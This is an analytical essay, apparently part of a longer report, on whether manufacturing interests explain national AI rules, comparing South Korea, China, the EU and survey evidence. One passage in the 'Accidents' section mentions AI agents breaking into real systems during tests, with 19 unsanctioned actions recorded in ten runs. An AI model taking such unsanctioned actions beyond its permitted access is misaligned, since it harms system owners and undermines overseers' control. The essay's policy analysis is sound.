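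His account of industry's role covers the search company Naver, the messaging company Kakao, start-ups, and American software firms, but not Samsung or Hyundai, which probably had little at stake. If a phone edits photos with AI, Samsung mainly has to tell the owner and label the results. For Hyundai, the main question was which cars would count as high-impact. When the act took effect, officials indicated that few systems other than fully driverless vehicles would qualify for now.

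The internet companies complained more publicly. Days after the vote, the Korea Internet Corporations Association published a paper arguing that the act could hold the industry back, according to Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*. Its chairman took part in a parliamentary hearing in February 2025 where industry called for a grace period of two to three years (Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*).

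In December 2024, Mydaily reported fears in the AI industry that classing the AI in engineered products such as self-driving cars and medical devices as high-impact would shrink those sectors. Companies would have to write risk plans and keep records in addition to following existing rules.

In December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' association whose members include large manufacturers, asked the government to extend the suspension of fines, which ends in January 2027, because the detailed criteria were still unsettled (Electronic Times, 2026). One AI developer told the federation that a company could build its system around the provisional criteria and then have to rebuild it. The request was one of 169, which also covered other subjects, including energy. A bank or a software company could have made the same complaint, so it is weak evidence of what manufacturers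 in particular want.

### Who owes duties to whom

The EU's AI Act separates the provider of an AI system from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The Korean act puts everyone in the AI business into one category, "AI business operators", and requires them to protect "users". In 2025 the ministry drafted rules under which an organisation that only uses AI in its own work is normally a user, not an operator. Park argues that the ministry did this to reduce overlapping regulation without asking parliament to change the law.

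Suppose a Korean company buys an image-recognition model, turns it into software that finds tumours, and sells the software to a hospital. In South Korea, the model's developer and the software company are both operators with duties, and the hospital is a user they have to protect. In the EU, the hospital would also have duties, such as assigning trained staff to oversee the system.

This moved duties up the supply chain, as the placement claim predicts, but not away from product makers. Hyundai benefits when it buys software to screen job applicants, because it becomes a user, but not when it sells a driverless car, because it is still an operator. Nothing in Park's account suggests that manufacturers asked for the change. He criticises it for making developers protect sophisticated customers who often have more control over how the system operates.

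BSA, which represents American software companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the ministry to limit developers' duties by applying the high-impact rules to complete AI systems and not to the models inside them. That would favour a company that sells only a model over one that builds the model into a scanner. Park reports that the government considered such requests carefully, partly because of its alliance and trade relations with the United States.

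The boundary between operators and users is still unclear. The lawyer Kang Ji-won said at a seminar in November 2026 that a bank could develop its own AI to assess loan applications and argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI. It might then have no duty to tell applicants about the AI (Kim (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). At the same event, Jung Jun-hwa of the parliament's research service said the act doesn't adequately settle how developers and operators should share responsibility for accidents or how victims get compensation.

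### A year without fines

The ministry said it would generally hold off on investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. In its own documents, the ministry described the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium" (IAPP, *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*). When the draft rules appeared in 2025, civic groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry said it would hurt competitiveness (Lee 2025, *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*).

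Enforcement in 2026 therefore consisted mostly of answering questions. By September, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, including 212 about telling users about AI and labelling its output and 117 about whether a system counted as high-impact (Cho (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). In a survey of 101 start-ups presented in January, only 2 percent had a plan and were preparing to comply.

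The ministry is revising its high-impact guidelines to reduce confusion in fields such as medicine and transport, and aims to finish in January 2027, or by mid-2027 at the latest (Seoul Shinmun's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026)). A parliamentary committee is considering a bill that would divide the labelling duty between model developers and the companies that use their models.

On 6 November 2026, the presidential committee on AI strategy decided that the government should generally amend the AI Basic Act and existing laws before writing new AI laws, with a separate law for defence and security (Kim's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (2026)). This brings South Korea somewhat closer to Japan's approach, but South Korea is keeping the AI Basic Act, which is a horizontal law.

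### China's rules for what AI tells the public

China regulates AI that produces content for the public much more strictly than South Korea does. Besides the rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI that Tonev compared with American policy, Park lists a regulation on deepfakes, in force since January 2023, and one on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025. The labelling rule requires companies to add both a visible label and hidden data that software can read.

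China's generative AI rules apply to services for the public and exempt companies that use the technology only internally. Companies whose public services could influence public opinion have to register them with the internet regulator and assess their security. A factory can therefore use a language model to plan maintenance without registering it, but a carmaker whose voice assistant talks to drivers comes under the rules. The carmakers NIO and Li Auto have both registered the models behind their assistants.

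These rules mainly serve the state's own aims, above all control over political speech. Manufacturers gain from the internal-use exemption, but it also suits a government that wants AI to spread through the economy quickly. The state sometimes protects AI companies as well. According to the University of Turku analysis, action against counterfeit AI services shielded domestic leaders such as DeepSeek from confusion in the market.

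A general AI law has made little progress. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. A group of scholars published their own proposal in March 2024, but Park thinks it is unlikely to be adopted. In October 2025 lawmakers instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, and the change took effect in January 2026.

### The Xiaomi crash

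On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was travelling at 116 kilometres an hour on an expressway in Anhui province, with its driver-assistance system steering. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead. According to Xiaomi's account of the car's data, the system warned of an obstacle, the driver took over about a second later, and the car hit a concrete barrier between two and four seconds after the warning. Its last recorded speed was 97 kilometres an hour. The three university students in the car died.

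Under the UN's model of a careful driver, which Japan uses to judge self-driving cars, a driver needs about 115 metres to stop from that speed. The car would cover that distance in 3.6 seconds, so even an alert driver might not have avoided the crash.

Regulators had begun to tighten the rules before the crash.

| Date | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Regulators issued mandatory standards on cybersecurity, software updates and data recorders in automated cars | They have applied to new models since January 2026 |
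| February 2025 | A notice tightened control of software updates | Carmakers may not use updates to hide defects |
| March 2025 | The Xiaomi crash | Three deaths |
| April 2025 | The industry ministry met about 60 companies | It told them to stop advertising "autonomous" driving and testing unfinished features on customers |
| September 2025 | The ministry published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance | The draft set January 2027 as the start date for new models |
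| September 2025 | Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s | It updated the assistance software |
| December 2025 | The ministry approved two cars that can drive themselves in limited conditions | Changan and BAIC could begin trials on set roads |
| February 2026 | Regulators issued a mandatory standard for door handles | From January 2027, new models need a mechanical release |

The draft standard for driver assistance covers systems that keep a car in one lane, change lanes, or follow a route. It would require a car to check that drivers have their hands on the wheel and are watching the road, warn them if not, and stop offering assistance to those who keep ignoring the warnings.

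The crash seems to have sped up the rules more than it caused them. The February notice came a month before the crash. Shortly before the notice, BYD had announced that it would fit driver assistance to nearly all its models, including one that costs less than 70,000 yuan (about $10,000). Regulators already had reason to worry about companies overselling a fast-spreading technology. After the crash, they turned from software updates to advertising and driver attention, where the danger had become obvious to the public.

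The government also wants Chinese carmakers to lead the world in self-driving technology, and a series of fatal crashes could damage their reputation at home and abroad. The same ministry that restricted advertising in April approved the first self-driving models in December.

China hasn't put other machines under comparable AI rules. Standards and certification for factory robots are largely voluntary, and China appears to have no equivalent of the EU rule that requires an outside body to assess self-learning safety software. It installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, so machine safety there depends heavily on ordinary factory rules. However, software that helps doctors diagnose disease needs the medical regulator's approval.

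### What the two cases support

Neither country supports the strictness claim. South Korea's economy depends more on manufacturing than Germany's, yet its fines are tiny and the ministry suspended them for the first year. Its law is stricter than Japan's, but civic groups and a ministry seeking authority explain that better than manufacturing does. South Korea's liability rules have been tough since 2018, when courts gained the power to award triple damages against manufacturers that knew of a dangerous defect and did nothing. Manufacturers did not ask for that reform, which came after humidifier disinfectants killed more than 1,000 people. China's strictest AI rules concern speech, and its rules for cars have become strict partly because people died.

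The claim about the form of rules fits China better than South Korea. China regulates driver assistance through sectoral law with technical standards, and engineers from carmakers and suppliers sit on the committee that drafts the standards. Unlike the EU's harmonised standards, however, these are mandatory, so a company can't choose another design and prove that it is equally safe. South Korea chose a horizontal law, which counts against the claim, although Article 34 and the decision to amend existing laws first leave room for sectoral rules.

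Only South Korea provides any evidence for the placement claim. The ministry there moved duties away from organisations that use AI, but not from manufacturers that build it into products. In China, regulators hold the carmaker responsible for the whole car, even if it buys the driving software from Huawei or another supplier.

Evidence about what Chinese companies wanted is thin. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, describes China's private firms as "effectively subordinated to State objectives". Several large carmakers, including Changan and BAIC, are state-owned. A private company such as Xiaomi needs the industry ministry to approve its next car model and has little to gain from criticising it publicly. Industry associations also work under party supervision, so no Chinese equivalent of VDMA publishes objections to government drafts.

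Companies can still ask for things that fit the government's plans. Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder, is a deputy to the National People's Congress. In March 2025, weeks before the crash, he proposed faster mass production of self-driving cars and laws to allow it. He may have wanted this, or he may have proposed it only because it was safe. After the April meeting, carmakers quickly dropped terms such as "smart driving" from their advertising. They may have welcomed a rule that also bound their rivals, as Stigler would expect, or they may simply have obeyed.

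## How much of the difference between countries does industry explain?

Two countries never differ only in manufacturing. South Korea's science ministry wanted more authority, the White House changed hands in January 2025, and China was already tightening its driver-assistance rules when three people died in a Xiaomi car. Comparing two countries can't separate such causes, because the countries usually differ in all of them at once. It is better to start with surveys in which hundreds or thousands of respondents in several countries answer the same questions.

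### What organisations told the Commission in 2020

From February to June 2020, a year before proposing the AI Act, the European Commission asked the public what rules it wanted for AI. It received 1,216 replies. Three political scientists later analysed the 505 from named organisations in the EU. Companies and business associations sent about 40 percent of the 505, and a quarter of those businesses worked in technology.

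The researchers gave each organisation two scores from 1 to 5. The first averages six answers about worries, for instance that AI may endanger safety or discriminate. The second averages six answers about how important mandatory requirements are, with 5 meaning "very important". These requirements cover training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety.

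| Respondent | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted the loosest rules, but the average business still rated binding requirements as important, with a score of 4.18. It was easy to support the requirements in 2020, before anyone had put a cost on them. In 2026, business associations such as BDI and Bitkom were campaigning to loosen them.

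Technology firms scored 4.06 on strictness and other businesses 4.22. With only 168 replies, a gap that small could easily be chance (p = 0.4). If engineering companies wanted much stricter rules than software companies, some of the difference should have appeared here. But the "other" group also includes retailers and consultants, whose answers could have hidden the engineering companies' views.

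Businesses were less strict about AI rules in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. The researchers measured the sector's strength with part of the Global AI Index, which combines 17 indicators such as the number of AI companies per head and start-up funding. A business's expected strictness score fell from about 4.4 in countries with the weakest sector to 4.1 in those with the strongest. The gap between businesses and everyone else also widened as the sector grew stronger.

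They also fitted a model in which each country has its own average. The standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, was 0.13 points between countries and 0.53 between respondents in the same country. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the countries' share of the variance is

0.13² / (0.13² + 0.53²) = 0.017 / 0.298 ≈ 0.06

After controlling for the type of organisation, country accounts for only about 6 percent of the remaining variation. The study doesn't measure manufacturing's share of the economy, but because that share varies between countries, it can explain at most this 6 percent, which also includes the effects of every other national difference, from legal tradition to the size of the AI sector.

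This limit applies to opinions, and governments might differ far more than organisations do, since a government has to settle on one position and may listen mostly to its largest industry. Many respondents also gave answers near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for countries to differ. A machine builder may well answer differently from a bank in the same country, and that would count here as a difference between respondents rather than between countries.

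### What the public wants

Governments also answer to voters, and a country with many engineers might have a more cautious public. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents first rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7, and then compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals. Each proposal aimed at people's safety or technological innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. The survey software combined these features at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one changed a proposal's chance of being chosen.

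Aiming at safety instead of innovation raised that chance by 12 percentage points on average. The table shows the results alongside manufacturing's share of GDP, which is approximate for Britain, Brazil, South Africa and India.

| | Manufacturing, % of GDP | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Preference for safety over innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 24.9 | 5.59 | Too weak to rule out chance |
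| Germany | 18.0 | 5.30 | Among the strongest |
| Brazil | 13 | 5.28 | Somewhat weaker |
| South Africa | 13 | 5.07 | Somewhat weaker |
| India | 13 | 4.77 | Modest |
| United States | 10.7 | 5.40 | Among the strongest |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 5.54 | Among the strongest |

Across all seven countries, support for regulation rises slightly with manufacturing (a correlation of about 0.24), but without China the correlation is about −0.36. Seven countries are too few to establish either result. The most industrial country has the weakest preference for safety over innovation, and the least industrial has one of the strongest.

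Germany applies the EU's AI Act, while the United States has no comparable federal law. Public opinion is a particularly poor explanation of this difference because it is nearly the same in both countries. Americans agreed slightly more than Germans that AI requires regulation, but the gap was 0.10 points, and answers within each country typically varied by about 1.5. Both publics strongly preferred safety to innovation, and both preferred rules from governments to rules from technology firms.

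The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic?* reports a similar comparison, in which Germans and Americans both rated most uses of AI above the middle of a seven-point scale. The clearest difference was that Germans were less convinced that technology makes a country rich. This might make German voters less receptive to arguments about innovation, but their chancellor still makes those arguments.

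Voters' opinions could still matter if politicians respond to them more in one country than in the other. A difference of a tenth of a point on an opinion scale would then matter less than how each parliament works, which has little to do with industry.

Lundgren and Tallberg also found no significant link between a person's occupation and support for regulation. Manual workers and managers each scored within 0.1 points of people outside the labour force, while people who saw AI as a serious risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who did not. The occupational categories don't record industry, so they group someone who works beside a robot with a bricklayer. The proposals concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, not cars or machines that a customer might buy.

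### The reversal around 1990

Vogel (2012), in *The Politics of Precaution*, compared American and European rules on health, safety and the environment over five decades. American rules were generally stricter between 1960 and 1990, but European rules have been since about 1990. For example, American regulators led on car emissions, chemicals that damage the ozone layer and the approval of new drugs, while the EU later adopted stricter rules on hormones in beef, genetically modified crops and industrial chemicals.

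Industrial structure can't easily explain this reversal. Manufacturing was a larger share of the economy in Germany than in the United States throughout the period, and that share shrank gradually in both countries. If a large engineering sector made a country stricter, Germany and its neighbours should already have been stricter than the United States in 1975, and if it made a country laxer, they should have stayed laxer after 1990. Industry could still have mattered in combination with something that did change. For instance, German exporters might have accepted stricter rules once those rules applied to the whole European market.

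The date is approximate, since Vogel's earlier essay, *The politics of risk regulation in Europe and the United States* (2003), placed the change in the mid-1980s. His examples come mostly from food, chemicals and the environment. Product liability, which matters more to a machine builder, did not follow the same path, because American juries could award punitive damages both before and after 1990. The timing argument therefore weakens the general claim about strictness more than it weakens a claim about machines and cars.

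*The Politics of Precaution* (2012), Vogel's own summary in The Regulatory Review, gives three causes for the reversal. First, Europeans became more alarmed about risks, while Americans became more satisfied with their existing rules. Second, American federal politics split along party lines, while European politicians on the right often kept supporting stricter standards. Third, the US and the EU came to require different evidence. American courts and agencies increasingly required a formal risk assessment before a new rule, which guards against restricting something harmless. After a series of regulatory failures, the best known involving mad cow disease, the EU adopted the precautionary principle, which lets officials restrict a product while its dangers are still uncertain.

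Beinisch (2012), in *Book Review*, doubted that these factors explain the shift. She found it unclear how to define and measure public opinion or policymakers' preferences in such different settings, and thought the factors worked well for telling the story but "less well as an explanatory framework". Her criticism doesn't affect the argument about timing, which depends only on the reversal having happened, not on Vogel's account of its causes.

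### What the European Union adds

Vogel put the EU's growing role as a regulator first among his explanations, according to Newswise's *Role Reversal*. EU policymakers tied the expansion of the single market to increasingly strict standards. A country that joins the EU takes on its rules regardless of what it manufactures.

The effect of EU membership is easiest to see by comparing Switzerland with its neighbours. Switzerland has large machinery and medical device industries, and Hall and Soskice classify it as a coordinated economy like Germany and Austria. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and 19 countries that have no leading developer of their own. It found one instrument and no binding law in Switzerland. It also found no national law with binding duties on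 general-purpose AI in Germany or France, so all the binding rules there come from the EU.

Germany and Switzerland have similar industry but very different AI law, so EU membership appears to matter much more than manufacturing. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of membership, though. An expert consulted by Schwab and colleagues attributed the gap in Swiss law to the AI Act's reach beyond the EU. Swiss companies that sell in the EU have to follow the Act anyway, so their government can leave regulation to the EU. Without the EU, Germany might have written its own AI law.

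EU institutions also can't explain why members disagree, because all 27 governments negotiated under the same treaties when they divided over machinery. Manufacturing's share of their economies explained little of that division either.

### Where the leading developers are

*What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?* (Chhangani and Kumar, 2025) attributes the gap between American and European policy to differences in regulatory philosophy, economic structure and geopolitical position. Economic structure includes both the size of a country's engineering industry and whether it has large AI developers, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. The United States has a relatively small engineering industry and most of the largest AI developers, while Germany has a large engineering industry and none of those developers. A German government that wants duties on model developers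 may be protecting its machine builders, or it may have no large developer to protect.

The American and Japanese positions on who should carry the duties are consistent with where developers are located. According to the University of Turku analysis, the White House's March 2026 proposals would stop states from regulating model development and from making developers liable when others misuse their models. Japan has no developer comparable in size to those in the United States, and it is preparing penalties for providers of the most advanced models. The placement claim predicts both positions, but a government with no interest in manufacturing could have taken either.

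The developers' location explains strictness less well. None of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied has a developer above their threshold, which they take from a Californian law and which excludes France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Lacking such a developer does not reliably make governments strict, since ten of the 20, including Japan, have no binding provisions. Of the 85 binding provisions in the study, the EU has 26, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea 8.

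Manufacturing doesn't explain these numbers either. Britain, where manufacturing is 8 percent of GDP, has more binding provisions than South Korea, where it is 26.6 percent. Japan, at about 20 percent, has none. The number of provisions is a crude measure of strictness, since all twelve British ones are in two sectoral laws and none puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

Schwab and colleagues found that some of the most demanding bills come from countries with little AI industry. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted laws that would require providers to assess their models and report serious incidents, while countries with larger AI industries tend to choose voluntary rules. No parliament has passed any of the four bills, and drafting a bill costs a government much less than enforcing a law. Schwab and colleagues say their mapping raises the possibility that countries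 with less AI industry are more ambitious about regulation, but that it cannot test this.

Two places with leading developers don't fit that pattern. China has bound its developers with national rules since 2023, and California has gone further than most American states. In the 2020 consultation, businesses in countries with stronger AI sectors wanted looser rules, and their views were further from those of NGOs, unions and universities. This suggests that a government hosting an AI industry may face more pressure both for and against strict rules, with the outcome depending on its politics.

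### Legal tradition

Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026), in *A question of style?*, contrast the EU's comprehensive framework with the piecemeal, mostly voluntary federal approach in the United States. Such differences in regulatory style predate AI, as EU and US product-safety laws show.

Style, like industry, has trouble explaining the timing, because the American legal system did not fundamentally change around 1990. It also can't explain why Japan has a light AI law and South Korea has a horizontal law with fines, since both countries have civil-law systems that borrowed heavily from German law. Both also depend on manufacturing, so industry can't explain the difference either, and some other factor must.

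Tradition better explains which instruments a country uses. It also affects how much an instrument achieves, which makes countries harder to rank. Schwab and colleagues count 25 Japanese provisions on general-purpose AI, none of them in binding law. But an expert they interviewed said that Japanese companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and that the pressure comes through government purchasing. A company that wants to sell AI to a ministry has a strong reason to follow the ministry's guideline. Similarly, a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance risks losing its licence. Scoring only written law therefore makes Japan look laxer than it is in practice.

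AI developers do not need a ministry's approval, so guidance has less force over them than over carmakers. Industrial structure may therefore affect how well soft law works.

### Accidents

Accidents have prompted many of the safety rules in the countries this history covers, including rules for boilers in Germany and water heaters in Japan. Accidents lead to rules partly by alarming the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as risky want more regulation, which is consistent with this.

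Accidents explain the timing of government action better than they explain the differences between governments. In the summer of 2026, people everywhere could read about AI agents that had broken into real systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute alone recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. Members of Congress responded with liability bills, Japanese officials with plans for penalties, and the European Parliament with a debate that divided its parties. Since the accidents were the same, something else must explain why the responses differed.

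A country can tighten its rules after a disaster elsewhere. The United States never approved thalidomide for general sale, yet in 1962 Congress responded to the harm in Europe by requiring drug companies to prove that their products work. West Germany, where the drug did most of its damage, didn't pass its main reform until 1976. If accidents alone explained when countries tighten their rules, West Germany should have acted first.

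For cars and robots, industrial structure could influence which accidents happen and who hears about them. A country with many robots has more robot accidents, and its unions and insurers collect the records. Manufacturing could therefore lead to strict rules whether or not manufacturers want them. This effect should be strongest where workers are well organised. But by the same reasoning, China would have strict rules for its many factory robots, and its rules are largely voluntary.

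### Parties

Among rival explanations, party politics has the best evidence from cases where industry stayed the same. Virginia's legislature and governor disagreed about an AI bill in 2025. The US federal government reversed its AI policy when the presidency changed hands that January. Germany's Social Democrats opposed a machinery exemption that their coalition partner wanted.

Partisan differences over AI policy more likely come from politicians, donors and activists than from voters. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, neither support for regulation nor the choice between safety and innovation depended on whether people leaned left or right. The survey also supports this explanation indirectly, because people with high incomes, degrees and managerial jobs cared less about putting safety first than other respondents did, and politicians are more likely to listen to such people.

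The party in power explains changes in a country's position better than it explains the country's usual position. In 2023, a German government led by Social Democrats asked for developers of foundation models to regulate themselves. In 2026, one led by Christian Democrats asked for relief for industrial AI. Both wanted lighter duties for companies they hoped would succeed, though not the same ones. This continuity is some evidence that economic interest shapes Germany's usual position, while party may have more influence on which companies benefit.

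### Competition with other powers

CERRE, whose project received support from Amazon and Microsoft among others, writes that the American federal government now justifies its influence over AI mainly by the need to win a race with China. German industry makes the same argument about competing with both the United States and China.

The race between the United States and China is a weak explanation for lighter AI rules, because governments have not consistently relaxed their rules as the race tightened. The Biden administration was already restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, a year before it ordered the largest developers to share their safety tests with the government. California and New York passed safety laws for the largest models, although they face the same Chinese competitors as the White House. China adopted binding rules earlier than the United States. Politicians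 can use the race to defend almost any policy, so it is little help in predicting which one they will choose.

Competition seems to affect people's views on international rules. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, respondents in Germany, Britain, Brazil, India and South Africa preferred international regulation to national regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. This could matter to machine exporters, who gain most from common standards, because the United States and China may be unwilling to agree on them.

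### A study that could separate the causes

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published cross-country regression that tests whether industrial structure predicts how strict a country's AI rules are. The closest ones measure other outcomes. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) uses 60 observations to compare coordinated with liberal market economies. Coordinated economies scored 4.9 points higher on an index of AI readiness, but the standard error was 3.4, so the difference could be chance. They also exported about six times as much high technology after adjusting for population, income and urbanisation. A gap that large probably reflects other differences between the countries in a small sample, and a regression on AI rules would have the same problem.

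*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) found that an index of how exposed a country's jobs are to AI predicted how much its people used AI in three datasets. The index added almost nothing once the analysis included national income and the share of white-collar jobs. Manufacturing's share of the economy is also related to income and to the kinds of jobs people have, so any apparent effect on AI rules could disappear in the same way.

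The number of countries is a further obstacle. With *n* countries, the weakest correlation that a simple study can reliably detect is about

r = tanh(2.8 / √(n − 3))

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent and 2.8 is the value for the usual standards of a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect. For the 27 EU members, r is 0.52. Squaring it gives 0.27, so industry would have to explain more than a quarter of the variation between governments before a study could count on noticing it. For the 50 American states the figure is 15 percent. If industry explained 6 percent, the most that the 2020 consultation allows it for opinions, a study would need about 130 countries. Allowing for six rival explanations would require even more.

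A better design would compare products within each country. Suppose researchers scored how strict each government wanted the AI rules to be for each product, from 0 to 10, and Germany scored 4 on machinery and 7 on toys while Cyprus scored 6 on both. The size of Germany's machinery industry could explain why Germany wanted looser rules for machinery than for toys. German law, political parties and attitudes to risk can't easily explain the 3-point gap, because they apply to both products. The danger of machinery can't either, because machines are equally dangerous in Cyprus.

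In general form, the model is

p = β × m + country + product + error

Here p is a government's position on one product, and m is that product's share of the country's economy. The country term absorbs everything about a country that affects its positions on all products equally, and the product term absorbs everything about a product that affects all governments' positions equally. The coefficient β then measures whether a government's position on a product varies with that product's share of the economy. Before the AI Omnibus, Annex I of the AI Act listed 20 product laws, so 27 governments would give up to 540 positions. One government's positions tend to be correlated, so these would not be 540 independent observations, but they would contain far more information than 27 national averages.

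Researchers would need separate scores for strictness, form and placement, because a government can want looser duties for its carmakers and stricter ones for their suppliers. They could also add a second measure of m that counts only companies headquartered in the country, to test whether foreign ownership of its car factories makes Slovakia behave differently from Germany.

Scoring the governments' positions would be the hard part. The written comments that 21 governments sent in February 2026 are a start, but many discuss only the products that interested the government. A government that didn't mention lifts might have been satisfied or indifferent. Researchers could fill the gaps by interviewing officials, preferably before those officials knew which side had won.

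Elections and accidents would help separate the remaining causes. If a government's position on machinery changed after an election but its position on toys didn't, the effect of party would depend on the industry. The American states could provide a similar test, since Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* has already examined all the AI bills that state legislators introduced from January 2023 to October 2025. The bills would have to be scored for what they require, because a state can introduce many weak bills without being stricter than a state that passes one strong bill.

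The design can't measure the EU's own influence, because every government it covers is a member. To measure that, researchers would have to add Switzerland and Britain and score their positions on the same products. Even then, two countries outside the EU would provide only suggestive evidence.
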